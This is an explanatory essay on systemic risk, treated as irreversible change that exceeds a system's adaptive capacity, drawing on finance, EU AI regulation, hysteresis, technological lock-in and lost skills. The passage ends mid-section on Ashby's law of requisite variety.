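# Systemic risk as irreversible change that overwhelms a system's capacity to adapt

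## What systemic risk means and what this definition adds

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system breaks down, not just one of its parts. Economists developed the idea to explain banking crises, in which trouble at one bank can force many others to close. Its meaning has shifted as researchers have applied it to power grids, food supply, the climate and the internet, and EU law now uses it for large online platforms and the most advanced AI models. Most definitions describe how a failure spreads. A few also consider whether anyone can undo the resulting change and whether the system can adapt to it. This definition makes those two questions central, so it covers a narrower and more serious set of risks.

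A bank run is the standard example. Imagine a bank that owes its depositors 95 million euros. It holds 10 million in cash and has 90 million out in loans, which leaves the owners a stake of 5 million to absorb losses. Borrowers will repay over many years, but depositors can ask for their money today. If the bank has to sell loans quickly to raise cash, buyers will pay only 80 cents for each euro of loans.

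Then a rumour prompts people to withdraw their money. The bank pays the first 10 million from its cash and loses nothing. After that it has to sell loans, and it loses 25 cents on every further euro it pays out. At 30 million of withdrawals the cushion is gone, and beyond that point the bank owes more than it has. So a depositor who expects withdrawals to stop at 20 million can safely leave their money in the bank, while one who expects them to pass 30 million ought to withdraw. If enough depositors expect withdrawals to pass 30 million, their own withdrawals will push the total past that point and make the bank insolvent.

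Most of the field's basic vocabulary applies to this case. Withdrawals cause losses and losses cause withdrawals, which is a feedback: a process whose result acts back on its own cause. The 30 million mark is a tipping point, a level of pressure past which a system moves by itself to a different lasting state, in this case a closed bank. If the failed bank owed money to other banks, or if their customers take fright at the sight of the queue, the run becomes a cascade, a chain in which one failure causes others in dependent parts or systems. The banks together form a system, meaning a set of parts whose interactions produce behaviour that no part has alone. (No bank can have a nationwide credit shortage by itself.)

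A system's essential function is what it must keep doing to count as having survived, and an analyst has to state it before judging any risk to the system. In 1992, the economist E. Philip Davis pointed to two such functions for finance, the payments mechanism and the allocation of capital. By that standard, a country's banking system can lose a large bank and still work, so long as people can pay each other and sound firms can borrow.

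### From banks to almost everything

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) traces interest in systemic risk to the Great Depression and the formal concept to the finance literature of the 1980s and 1990s. The concept entered policy with the 1990 Lamfalussy Report, in which central bankers examined how banks settle their debts to one another. One of the most cited definitions, from George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott in 2003, is the probability that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to "individual parts or components". After the 2008 crash, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz emphasized the chain of events in which one shock causes successive losses across institutions or markets. The EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board in 2010 added damage outside finance, to the internal market and the real economy. These definitions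 all cover how far a failure spreads but not how long the damage lasts.

Also in 2003, a report on emerging risks by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, extended the term beyond finance. It applied the term to the systems on which society depends, such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. In 2013 the physicist Dirk Helbing defined systemic risk for any network as the risk of failures that depend on each other, rather than failures that are statistically independent. If a hundred components each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and fail independently, ten or more will fail in the same year less than once in ten million years on average. Such a year can be far more likely if one component's failure can cause others to fail.

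In 2015 the sociologist Miguel Centeno and colleagues applied the network idea at its largest scale, to a global system of tightly coupled flows of information, capital, goods, services and people. In 2018 the International Risk Governance Center, a research body in Lausanne, issued guidelines for governing such risks. According to Hacker and colleagues, the guidelines favour self-organisation, repeated adaptation and better preparation for shocks. Adaptation thus enters the literature as a way to treat systemic risk, and its failure is not part of the definition. In 2022 a joint briefing note by the International Science Council and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction reviewed the term and associated it with impacts that cascade across sectors and borders and can end in the collapse of systems. In the same year Ortwin Renn and colleagues characterised systemic risk by high complexity,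 uncertainty and ambiguity, and by effects beyond the system where the trouble started.

By then the term could cover almost any kind of harm that spread. Hacker and colleagues complain that people often treat systemic risk as something they will recognise when they see it, which is little help to those who have to measure or regulate it.

### The working definition

In the working definition, a systemic risk is the possibility of a change that

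1. affects a whole system,
2. cannot be undone in the time that matters at a bearable cost, and
3. exceeds what the system can adjust to while keeping its essential functions.

This definition combines ideas from several fields, and no single author or official body has published it in this form. The whole-system clause comes from finance and from research on risk in networks. The irreversibility clause comes mostly from climate science and the economics of decisions that are expensive to reverse. The adaptation clause comes from ecological research on resilience, which is how much disturbance a system can absorb while keeping its essential functions.

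"Irreversible" here means impossible to undo within a stated time and at a stated cost, though not necessarily forever. A cleared forest that needs four hundred years to grow back is an irreversible loss to someone planning for their grandchildren, but a temporary one to a geologist. Adaptive capacity, the standard for judging a change in the definition's last clause, is a system's ability to change its own behaviour or structure so that its essential functions continue under new conditions.

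Under Kaufman and Scott's definition, the danger of a run that closes banks across a country is enough to count as a systemic risk. Under the working definition, it also matters whether the change can be undone and whether the system can adapt. Suppose the central bank lends cash against the banks' loans, so that no bank has to sell them at 80 cents. The run may then stop within days and payments resume. The whole system was in danger, but the authorities could undo the change at a bearable cost, and the system could adjust. Now suppose that payments stop for months, sound firms close for lack of credit and their workers leave the country. Cheap loans a year later will not bring those firms back, so this event comes much closer to meeting all three clauses.

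The drawback of this precision is that the verdict depends on the time, cost and essential function an analyst chooses. Honest analysts can therefore disagree about the same event, and a dishonest one can choose a time horizon that gives the desired answer. Older definitions involve similar choices but leave them unstated, since whether a "whole system" has broken down also depends on what the system was for. A more practical worry is that the definition would make a poor guide for a bank supervisor, who has good reason to prevent even crises from which the economy will eventually recover. The definition identifies a deeper kind of harm and does not replace the financial meaning.

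### Where irreversibility and adaptation already appear

The closest published work to this definition is *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note published by the UN disaster office. It lists hazards that could grow into a global catastrophic risk (a very large loss of life and well-being worldwide) or an existential one (human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects). The team started with a UN catalogue of 302 hazards, drew on 254 survey responses from experts, and held two rounds of consultation. They selected ten hazards, including deadly pandemics, nuclear winter and infrastructure disruption, then added climate change and AI as processes that can create or amplify other hazards.

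The team then described ten traits that these hazards tend to share. One is "irreversible systemic shifts in socioeconomic systems". Another is the power to overwhelm or bypass societies' existing capacity to respond and recover. These two traits overlap with the working definition, but the list does not require them to occur together, whereas the definition does. The other eight traits include global scope and the erosion of trust.

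The wording is also looser. Stauffer and colleagues illustrate an irreversible shift with armed conflicts that leave "lasting" upheaval, but they don't specify a time or cost. Their example of overwhelmed capacity is Hurricane Katrina, which killed more than 1,200 people in the United States in 2005 and was more than local, state and federal authorities could handle. That was a failure of emergency response, but adaptive capacity is broader. A society can reorganise itself after its rescue services fail, or never do so even if they work well.

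Hacker and colleagues approach the problem from a regulatory perspective. They propose four criteria for systemic risks from AI and online platforms: the scale and scope of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, potential irreversibility, and complexity, such as interconnections through which failures cascade in ways nobody can fully predict. They derive these criteria from definitions in complexity science, nuclear safety and finance. The derivation looks weak for irreversibility, since none of the seven definitions they reprint mentions it, and that criterion is probably better read as their own addition.

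It is a useful addition, though they apply it unevenly. On discrimination by widely used AI models, they argue that apologies and software updates cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion. On AI-generated falsehoods, they argue only that the cumulative loss of trust in information is difficult to reverse. On environmental damage, they note that carbon stays in the atmosphere for centuries. They give a timescale only for carbon and don't give a cost for any of the three examples. The four criteria do not include adaptation.

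### The wording of EU law

Two European texts belong in the comparison. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains a binding definition of systemic risk for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for these models.

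Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk by three elements. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model to the products that other firms build on it. Judging by Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, the amendments of July 2026 did not change these definitions.

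The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions neither irreversibility nor adaptation. But Article 3(49) includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as one kind of "serious incident". Irreversibility therefore helps to classify an accident that has already happened, but it plays no part in deciding beforehand which risks are systemic.

The Code comes closer to this definition. Appendix 1.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* divides the characteristics of systemic risk into essential and contributing ones. The essential ones repeat the three elements of Article 3(65). The six contributing ones are that the risk grows with a model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, materialises quickly, compounds or cascades, is difficult or impossible to reverse, and lets a small number of actors or events cause disproportionate harm.

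The entry on reversal covers permanent changes and lasting ones that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". Its references to resources and time bring it very close to what the working definition means by "irreversible". The Code comes closest to addressing adaptation when it describes high-velocity risks as "potentially outpacing mitigations". This compares the speed of the harm with that of the safeguards, but the appendix does not cover whether a society could reorganise itself around the harm.

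Both are only contributing traits. Providers weigh them when they identify risks, but a risk can be systemic without either, and a fast and permanent change falls outside the category if it is not specific to high-impact capabilities. Cascading is also only a contributing trait, which is odd because researchers in finance and networks treat it as central to systemic risk. However, it is partly covered by the essential requirement that an impact can spread along the value chain.

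| Definition | What makes a risk systemic | Irreversibility | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and Scott (2003) | A whole system may break down | No | No |
| OECD (2003) | It affects systems on which society depends | No | No |
| Helbing (2013) | Dependent failures cascade through a network | No | No |
| Renn and colleagues (2022) | Complexity, uncertainty, ambiguity, effects on other systems | No | No |
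| Stauffer and colleagues, on escalating hazards | Ten shared traits | Yes | In part: response and recovery capacity |
| Hacker and colleagues | Scale, collective harm, potential irreversibility, complexity | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Link to high-impact capabilities, market impact, spread along the value chain | No | No |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 1.2 | The Act's three elements, with six contributing traits | Contributing only | In part: harm faster than mitigations, contributing only |

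### The Code's status in late 2026

The Code remains in use. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance.

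Codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity with the Act, according to recital 41 of the amending law of July 2026, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026). Providers may still rely on the Code to argue that they comply. Hacker and colleagues, by contrast, write that signatories who follow the Code enjoy a presumption of conformity with the parts of the Act that it covers.

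The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 under the timetable in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring of models after release.

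In October, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, were pressing for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

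### The tie to the most advanced models

Hacker and colleagues object mainly to the words "specific to" in the Act. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false information should count as systemic only when the most advanced models produce it. Image generators well behind the frontier have produced sexualised fakes of real people, and old AI systems in banks cause recurring failures. The rule also means that an older model can lose its classification when a stronger one appears, even though the older model's risks and uses have not changed.

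How much the rule excludes depends on its interpretation. If it covers only types of risk that no models but the most advanced pose, hardly anything qualifies, because older models also give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If the most advanced models only need to have the relevant capability, whether or not others share it, nearly everything qualifies, even text generation. Hacker and colleagues would prefer the broader reading but conclude that an intermediate one prevails. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm (European Commission, *Article 3*), so on that reading a risk is "specific" if this combination is significantly higher in the most advanced models. This would still exclude a grave danger that is about equal in old and new models.

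The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter also read the Act narrowly, and they approve of its narrow scope. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts worried that this threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and they asked the Commission to confirm that the duties cover only risks specific to frontier models.

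Much of this disagreement goes away once the two sides separate what a systemic risk is from who must act on it. Hacker and colleagues propose that the law define systemic risk without reference to a model's rank, and that a separate threshold, based on computing power, measured capabilities or company size, determine which providers carry the heavy duties. The drafters could then keep their short list of companies without treating older models as harmless.

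The working definition gives a further reason to separate systemic risk from frontier capability. Whether a change is reversible, and whether people can adjust to it, depends largely on the system that undergoes the change. A mediocre model that every hospital in a country relies on could be harder to remove than a brilliant one with few users. Still, the European Union's AI Act has some grounds for linking the two. According to *Recital 110*, part of the Act's preamble, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities as well as its reach. Societies have also had the least time to prepare for new capabilities, so being at the frontier is a reasonable warning sign that adaptation may fall short. But requiring every systemic risk from AI to involve frontier capabilities would exclude cases like the hospital model.

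## What makes a change irreversible

People call a change irreversible for three reasons. It may be impossible to undo, like the extinction of a species. It may be too expensive to undo, as when a country regrets its choice of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. Or it may be affordable to undo but take longer than the people affected can wait, as when a cleared forest needs four hundred years to grow back. The working definition covers all three because it sets limits on both the time and the cost of reversal.

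Whether a change is reversible depends partly on who has to reverse it, because a faster recovery often costs more. Suppose that a polluted aquifer would flush itself clean in 200 years, while pumping and filtering the water would take 15 years and cost 300 million euros. A large city could afford the cleanup, but a village of 500 people would have to wait the 200 years, so for practical purposes it would have lost its water.

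Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, sorts the uses of the word differently, into thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. The standard thermodynamic example is milk stirred into coffee, which never unmixes by itself. Doctors use the word for damage that no treatment can repair, and economists use it for spending that the spender cannot get back. The economic sense comes in degrees. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), drawing on the economics of investment in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that cars and office computers are partly irreversible purchases, since they usually resell for much less than the buyer paid.

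Manson also asks whether each sense only describes a change or partly passes judgement on it. That matters in environmental research, where "irreversible" often does both. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues reviewed 91 scientific articles in which reversibility or irreversibility mattered to the argument, in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (2024). About three quarters of the articles gave no definition. Some authors meant an absolute end, such as extinction, and others meant that nothing would recover on a timescale that people care about. Those timescales varied widely. Two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguished a "political" horizon of less than 100 years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

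The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, used to call a state irreversible if natural recovery took substantially longer than the system had needed to reach that state. Its latest full assessment instead compares recovery time with "the time scale of interest". If a wood burns down in a day and grows back in 60 years, the damage is irreversible under the older wording, taken literally, but reversible under the newer one for anyone interested in a period of 100 years. The newer wording is better because people can't tell from the speed of the damage how long they will have to live with it. But both versions count only natural recovery, and a definition meant for banks and power grids as well as glaciers also has to count what people can repair, and at what price.

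### The objection that every event is irreversible

Sunstein takes seriously the objection that every act is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way. If someone plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, that afternoon's work is lost for good. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it can't put the land to another use that May. If acts are described this narrowly, all of them are irreversible, and the word no longer distinguishes some acts from others.

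The opposite objection is that hardly anything is irreversible, because people with unlimited time, energy and money could undo the effects of almost any change.

Neither objection applies to a claim that names a function, a time and a cost, such as "Nobody can make this lake supply safe drinking water again within 20 years for less than 50 million euros." Both apply to the vaguer claim "The lake is irreversibly damaged." The lake can stop supplying drinking water and later start again, unlike a particular summer, which cannot return. The limits on time and money also exclude repairs that would need unlimited resources. The specific claim can turn out to be false, which is desirable in a claim of this kind.

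Judging reversal by whether a named function returns can miss the loss of something unique, which no substitute makes good. Sunstein says this is what people mean when they mourn a species or a wild place, and he distinguishes this conception of irreversibility from one based on the value of keeping options open. An analyst who names "timber supply" as the function of an ancient forest will accept a plantation as a full reversal, but most people who loved the forest will not. An analyst can avoid this confusion by stating whether the thing itself has to return or only what it did. A functional substitute is usually enough for a payments system, but usually not for a language or a species.

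Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that some losses count as irreparable because what people can do about them "is not enough". Reversal is often partial. For example, a court can release and compensate a wrongly convicted prisoner but cannot return the years spent in prison. An analyst would have to state how much recovery counts as reversal.

Irreversibility alone also doesn't determine how bad a change is. Sunstein's example is losing a wisdom tooth, a permanent loss that hardly anyone regrets. At most, irreversibility makes a serious harm more serious.

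The difficult cases are those in which a system stays in its new state even though the old conditions are within reach and a return looks possible. This can result from hysteresis, lock-in or the loss of the skills or equipment needed to return.

### Hysteresis

A system shows hysteresis if pressure must fall well below the level that caused a shift before the system shifts back. The simplest equation with this property is

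dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the condition of the system, such as the clarity of a lake, where higher values mean clearer water. Outside conditions are measured by h, which is higher when they are more favourable, so pollution lowers it. The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which x changes, so the system is at rest when the right-hand side equals zero.

At h = 0 the system has three resting points, at x = 1, x = 0 and x = −1. The two outer ones are stable. If x rises a little above 1, the right-hand side turns negative and x falls back, and if x drops a little below 1, it climbs again. The middle point is unstable, so x moves up to 1 from just above zero and down to −1 from just below. The same conditions therefore allow a clear lake or a murky one, and the lake's history determines which it is.

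As conditions get worse, h falls. For positive x, the expression x − x³ has a maximum of 0.385 at x = 0.577, where its slope, 1 − 3x², is zero. As long as h stays above −0.385, the expression can balance it and an upper resting point remains. Once h falls below −0.385, the right-hand side is negative for every positive x, so the upper resting point disappears and x falls to about −1.16.

Bringing h back to −0.3 doesn't return the system to the upper state, because the lower state is also stable there. By symmetry, the lower state disappears only when h rises above +0.385.

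| Conditions (h) | x while conditions worsen | x while conditions improve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 1.13 | −0.79 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.3 | 0.79 | −1.13 |
| −0.4 | −1.16 | −1.16 |

Whether people can reverse the shift depends on how far they can improve conditions. Suppose that h = 0.6 − P, where P is the amount of pollution. The lake turns murky when P passes 0.985 and clears only when P falls below 0.215, so polluters have to cut pollution by 78% to undo a shift that a 1% cut might have prevented. Now suppose that the lake's natural conditions are less favourable and h = 0.3 − P. The lake turns murky when P passes 0.685 and would clear only if P fell below −0.085. Pollution can't be negative, so even a complete ban would leave the lake murky for good. Buhr and colleagues describe a typology of ecological change that likewise treats irreversible change as a stronger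 form of hysteresis, with no shift back.

A system that has passed the threshold can sometimes still recover, because the slide takes time, especially if conditions are only just past the threshold. At h = −0.4 the system takes roughly 20 units of time to fall from the upper state to the lower one, whereas at h = 0 it recovers from a small disturbance in about one unit. If someone restores h to −0.3 while x is still above 0.34, the system climbs back to 0.79, so a brief overshoot does not always cause a collapse. Changing x directly can also reverse a collapse. At h = 0, if someone raises the lake's condition from −1 to just above zero, the lake will then clear by itself.

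Lake Veluwe, a shallow lake in the Netherlands, seems to have changed in roughly this way. In the 1960s its water was clear, and stoneworts, a kind of underwater plant, covered much of the bottom. Phosphorus from sewage and farms then fed algae that shaded the plants out. The vegetation collapsed around 1970, after phosphorus had risen above roughly 0.15 milligrams per litre. In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus inflow and began flushing the lake with cleaner water, but the plants did not take over again until the 1990s, when the concentration had fallen to about 0.10 milligrams per litre. Marten Scheffer and colleagues used the lake as an example of hysteresis in an influential 2001 article on sudden shifts in ecosystems.

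Plants hold the mud in place and keep the water clear, which lets in the light they need. In murky water, bream dig through the bare bottom for food and keep stirring it up. The lower threshold of 0.10 reflects fishing as well as phosphorus, because fishermen removed large numbers of bream in the 1990s. In the equation, they pushed x while the authorities were raising h. The murky state lasted about two decades, long enough to be irreversible for a hotel owner by the lake, though a water authority could treat it as temporary.

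Managers rarely know where such thresholds lie. Rosier and colleagues, quoted by Buhr and colleagues, warned in 2021 that without prior knowledge of a system, the only way to tell whether it has crossed a tipping point is generally to reverse the pressure and watch for hysteresis. By then it is too late to avoid the shift.

### Lock-in

Technologies can be hard to displace because many become more useful as more people adopt them, so one that gets ahead by luck may stay ahead. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process in a 1983 working paper and a well-known 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

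Suppose two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever suits them better at that moment, and keep it. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter values their favourite 2 units more than the alternative, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value. If A leads by 20 adopters, it gains 2 units of value over B, so someone who prefers B finds the two equally good. Beyond that lead, everyone chooses A, including people who prefer B, so the lead can only grow.

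Until then the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. If adopters who are undecided at a lead of exactly 20 pick the leader, one technology locks in after an average of 400 arrivals. When the two start level, each has an even chance of locking in. Once A is 10 ahead, its chance is 75%, although the only thing about A that has improved is its number of users.

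Reversal costs more the larger A's lead is. When A is 50 ahead, a government must pay the next adopter 3 units to choose B if they prefer B, and 7 if they prefer A. When A is 100 ahead, the payments are 8 and 12. To bring a lead of 100 down to 20, the government must pay 80 adopters in a row, at a total cost of about 484 units. From a lead of 200, the total is about 1,989, so doubling the lead roughly quadruples the cost. Stopping at 20 would waste most of the money, because even if the lead slips to 19 and the market is open again, A still has a 97.5% chance of winning.

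Arthur (1983) argues in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small subsidies to the excluded technology achieve nothing, while large ones can swing the whole market and drive out the former leader. A government that wants the two to coexist therefore has very little margin for error.

Individually sensible choices can lead everyone to adopt the worse technology. Suppose that all adopters are alike, that A is worth 10 units at first and gains 0.1 per adopter, and that B is worth 9 but gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards, because B stays at 9 while nobody uses it. Yet with more than five adopters, B would have been worth more than A with the same number.

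The model has limits, some of which Arthur explores. If the benefits of popularity level off, the technologies can share the market. In the example above, if the gain stopped growing after 15 adopters, popularity could never add more than 1.5 units, too little to outweigh a natural preference of 2, so nobody would switch. The model also leaves out coordination. Arthur's opening example is an island where drivers may choose either side of the road. Once most of them drive on one side, a small inducement will not get any one driver to switch. But a state can change a convention that no single driver can, though at some expense. In September 1967, after about four years of preparation, Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right overnight.

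### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, whose early machines jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and Remington took over production in 1873. There can't have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Rival designs soon solved the jamming problem by other means, and some had more convenient layouts. But the touch typing that spread in the late 1880s developed on Remington's keyboard.

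From then on, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and typists learned the machines that employers had. Because retraining typists was expensive and changing keyboards was cheap, the makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option between 1895 and 1905. David concluded that competition had driven the industry early into "the wrong system".

His evidence for "wrong" is weak. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. According to the Library of Congress (2023), production reportedly rose by about 74% in the Navy's tests. But August Dvorak was a Navy commander at the time, whose job was to find ways to speed up its work, so he was hardly neutral. A US government agency ran its own experiment in 1956 and kept QWERTY.

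Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed the typing experiments, the ergonomic studies and the history of competition between early keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior and judged it about as good as any alternative. The ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's average advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, reports these figures and uses them against the critics. He argues that in an ordinary competitive market, even a product that is a few per cent better should displace its rival unless something prevents it, and he takes that obstacle to be the one David described.

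This reply works only if switching is easy, which it isn't. Suppose a typist types for four hours each working day and would need 100 hours to relearn. A keyboard that is 5% faster would save them about 11 minutes a day, so they would recover the 100 hours after about 525 working days, or two years. At 2.3% it would take more than four years, and at 40%, the upper end of the range in an Apple advertisement that David quotes, about four months. Staying with QWERTY is therefore a reasonable decision for most people who already know it, if the ergonomic figures are right. The Navy's figures would mean that employers passed up a very large gain for decades, which is harder to believe.

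*Typing Errors*, a sceptical 1996 article in the magazine *Reason*, distinguishes the modest claim that the past influences the present and some things last from the much bolder claim that the past traps people in choices that no longer suit them. QWERTY is good evidence for the modest claim but poor evidence for the bold one. Irreversibility, as the working definition uses the word, requires only the modest claim, because a standard can be very expensive to leave even if it is perfectly good.

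Kay's own results support this. He found that the QWERTY layout was as close to optimal for preventing typewriter jams as its designers could have hoped in 1873. The layout stayed long after the jams disappeared, much as Lake Veluwe stayed murky after its phosphorus levels began to fall.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma that lock-in creates for anyone who wants to control a technology. Early on, a society can easily change the technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

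In Arthur's model, the cost of persuading people to adopt B instead of A rises steeply as A's lead grows. When A leads by 10, people who prefer B still choose it without payment, and 3 units are enough to win over someone who prefers A. At a lead of 1,000, it takes 98 units to win over someone who prefers B and 102 for someone who prefers A, and bringing the lead back to 20 would cost about 50,000. If A's side effects appear only after a thousand people have used it for some years, reversal will already be expensive by the time anyone has a reason to act.

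The dilemma is easy to overstate. Knowledge arrives gradually, and early users, laboratory tests or experience with similar products may give some warning. Costs also don't always rise as they do in the model, since a good adapter between two systems can keep the cost of switching low even when one of them has nearly all the users. Governments have also withdrawn very widely used technologies. But the dilemma does show that "we can always change it later" is a claim about future costs, and that the people who make it usually have no estimate of those costs.

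### Lost skills and discarded equipment

A change can also become irreversible through neglect. Once a new method works, people save money by selling the old machines, ending apprenticeships and throwing away the manuals. Eventually nobody can carry out the old method, even though it remains possible in principle and there may be no widely used rival technology blocking its return.

Manheim gives an example from farming in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. Decades ago, farmers tracked supplies and orders on paper, but a modern dairy farm may use software that runs on distant servers. If the servers fail, the farmer may have no record of supplies or past orders, and could end up unable to feed the cows. Paper is still available, but the records and habits that made it work are gone. Manheim thinks this kind of dependence is growing but probably not yet critical.

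A lost method can be slow and expensive to recover. Around 2000 the US government decided to refurbish an ageing nuclear warhead that contained a classified material known as Fogbank. The original factory no longer existed. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency had to build a new plant and work out the method again, which cost tens of millions of dollars more than planned and delayed the programme by at least a year. The new material did not behave like the old. Engineers eventually found that the original had depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, and that the modern process removed it. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known the impurity mattered, so better records would not have been enough.

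The United States had the money and time to reinvent Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material it had lost the knowledge to make, but a hospital that has to go back to paper on the day its computers fail has neither the money nor the time to reinvent its paper procedures.

This mechanism is hard to notice because the loss is gradual and nothing visibly breaks. A city might have 40 people who know how to run its water supply by hand, need at least 10 of them for the job, and lose 5% each year without replacing them. After 13 years about half would be left, and the city could still manage. After about 27 years the number would fall below 10, but the pumps would still be running normally. Training two people a year would have kept the number at 40. Once the last people who could teach the job have gone, the city has to work it out from scratch, perhaps during the emergency that made it necessary.

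## What adaptive capacity is and how its loss can be measured

A city's adaptive capacity includes people who can run its water supply by hand, even in years when nobody needs them. Such capacity is hard to measure because it can shrink unnoticed, and it is easy to confuse with several related ideas.

### One town, five abilities

Imagine a coastal town of 5,000 people who live mainly off a fishing harbour, where the sea rises by a centimetre a year. Suppose the town's essential function is to give its residents safe homes and a living.

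Robustness is the ability to resist change. If a town builds a sea wall, people behind it can live as before as long as the water stays below the top. But people who trust the wall build more houses behind it, so a flood that tops it does more damage. Hochrainer-Stigler, Boza and colleagues call this a levee effect in *Resilience of Systems to Individual Risk and Systemic Risk* and give New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina as an example.

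The IPCC's *Annex II Glossary* (2022) limits coping to basic functioning "in the short to medium term". When a storm overtops a flood wall, for example, residents cope by filling sandbags, sleeping in the school gym and living on their savings. A town might cope with one flood a decade indefinitely, but a flood every winter would use up those savings.

Resilience, meaning how much disturbance the town can absorb and keep working, goes back to the ecologist C. S. Holling. In 1973 he separated it from stability, which is a quick and smooth return to equilibrium. One of his examples was the spruce budworm, an insect that is rare in eastern Canada for decades and then kills most of the mature fir trees in an outbreak. Its numbers swing wildly, yet the insect, its predators and the forest all persist. A town can be resilient in the same way if trade collapses after each flood but the boats go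 out again and the people stay. Engineers often use "resilience" for the speed of return instead, so the meaning depends on the author.

Adaptive capacity is the town's ability to change how it works. *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* (Walker, Holling and colleagues, 2004) defines a related concept, adaptability, as the capacity of the people in a system to influence its resilience. They can do this in four ways. The town's residents could raise their houses so that they survive deeper floods, rebuild their savings so that they are further from ruin when the next flood comes, restore a salt marsh so that storms disrupt the town less, or persuade the national government to share the cost of repairs.

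Transformability is the capacity to create a fundamentally new system once the old one has become untenable. A coastal town, for example, might give up its harbour, move ten kilometres inland and find another way to earn money. Walker and colleagues describe a case in south-eastern Zimbabwe, where decades of cattle ranching had degraded the land. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, ranchers removed their livestock and fences, merged many ranches into a few wildlife conservancies, and lived off tourism and hunting.

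Whether moving inland counts as adaptation depends on what the town's essential function is. The town has adapted if its function is to give residents safe homes and a living, but if it is to be a working harbour on this particular bay, the system has ended and another has replaced it. Walker and colleagues admit that the line between adapting and becoming a different system is fuzzy, and the IPCC draws it elsewhere, treating "transformational adaptation" as one kind of adaptation. The answer also depends on the scale of the system. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) notes that a large system may have to transform some of its smaller parts radically to keep its own identity. A country can adapt to rising seas by giving up a town, even though the town itself does not survive.

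### Ashby's law of requisite variety

To hold a quantity steady, a person or system needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), formulated this in 1956 as the law of requisite variety.

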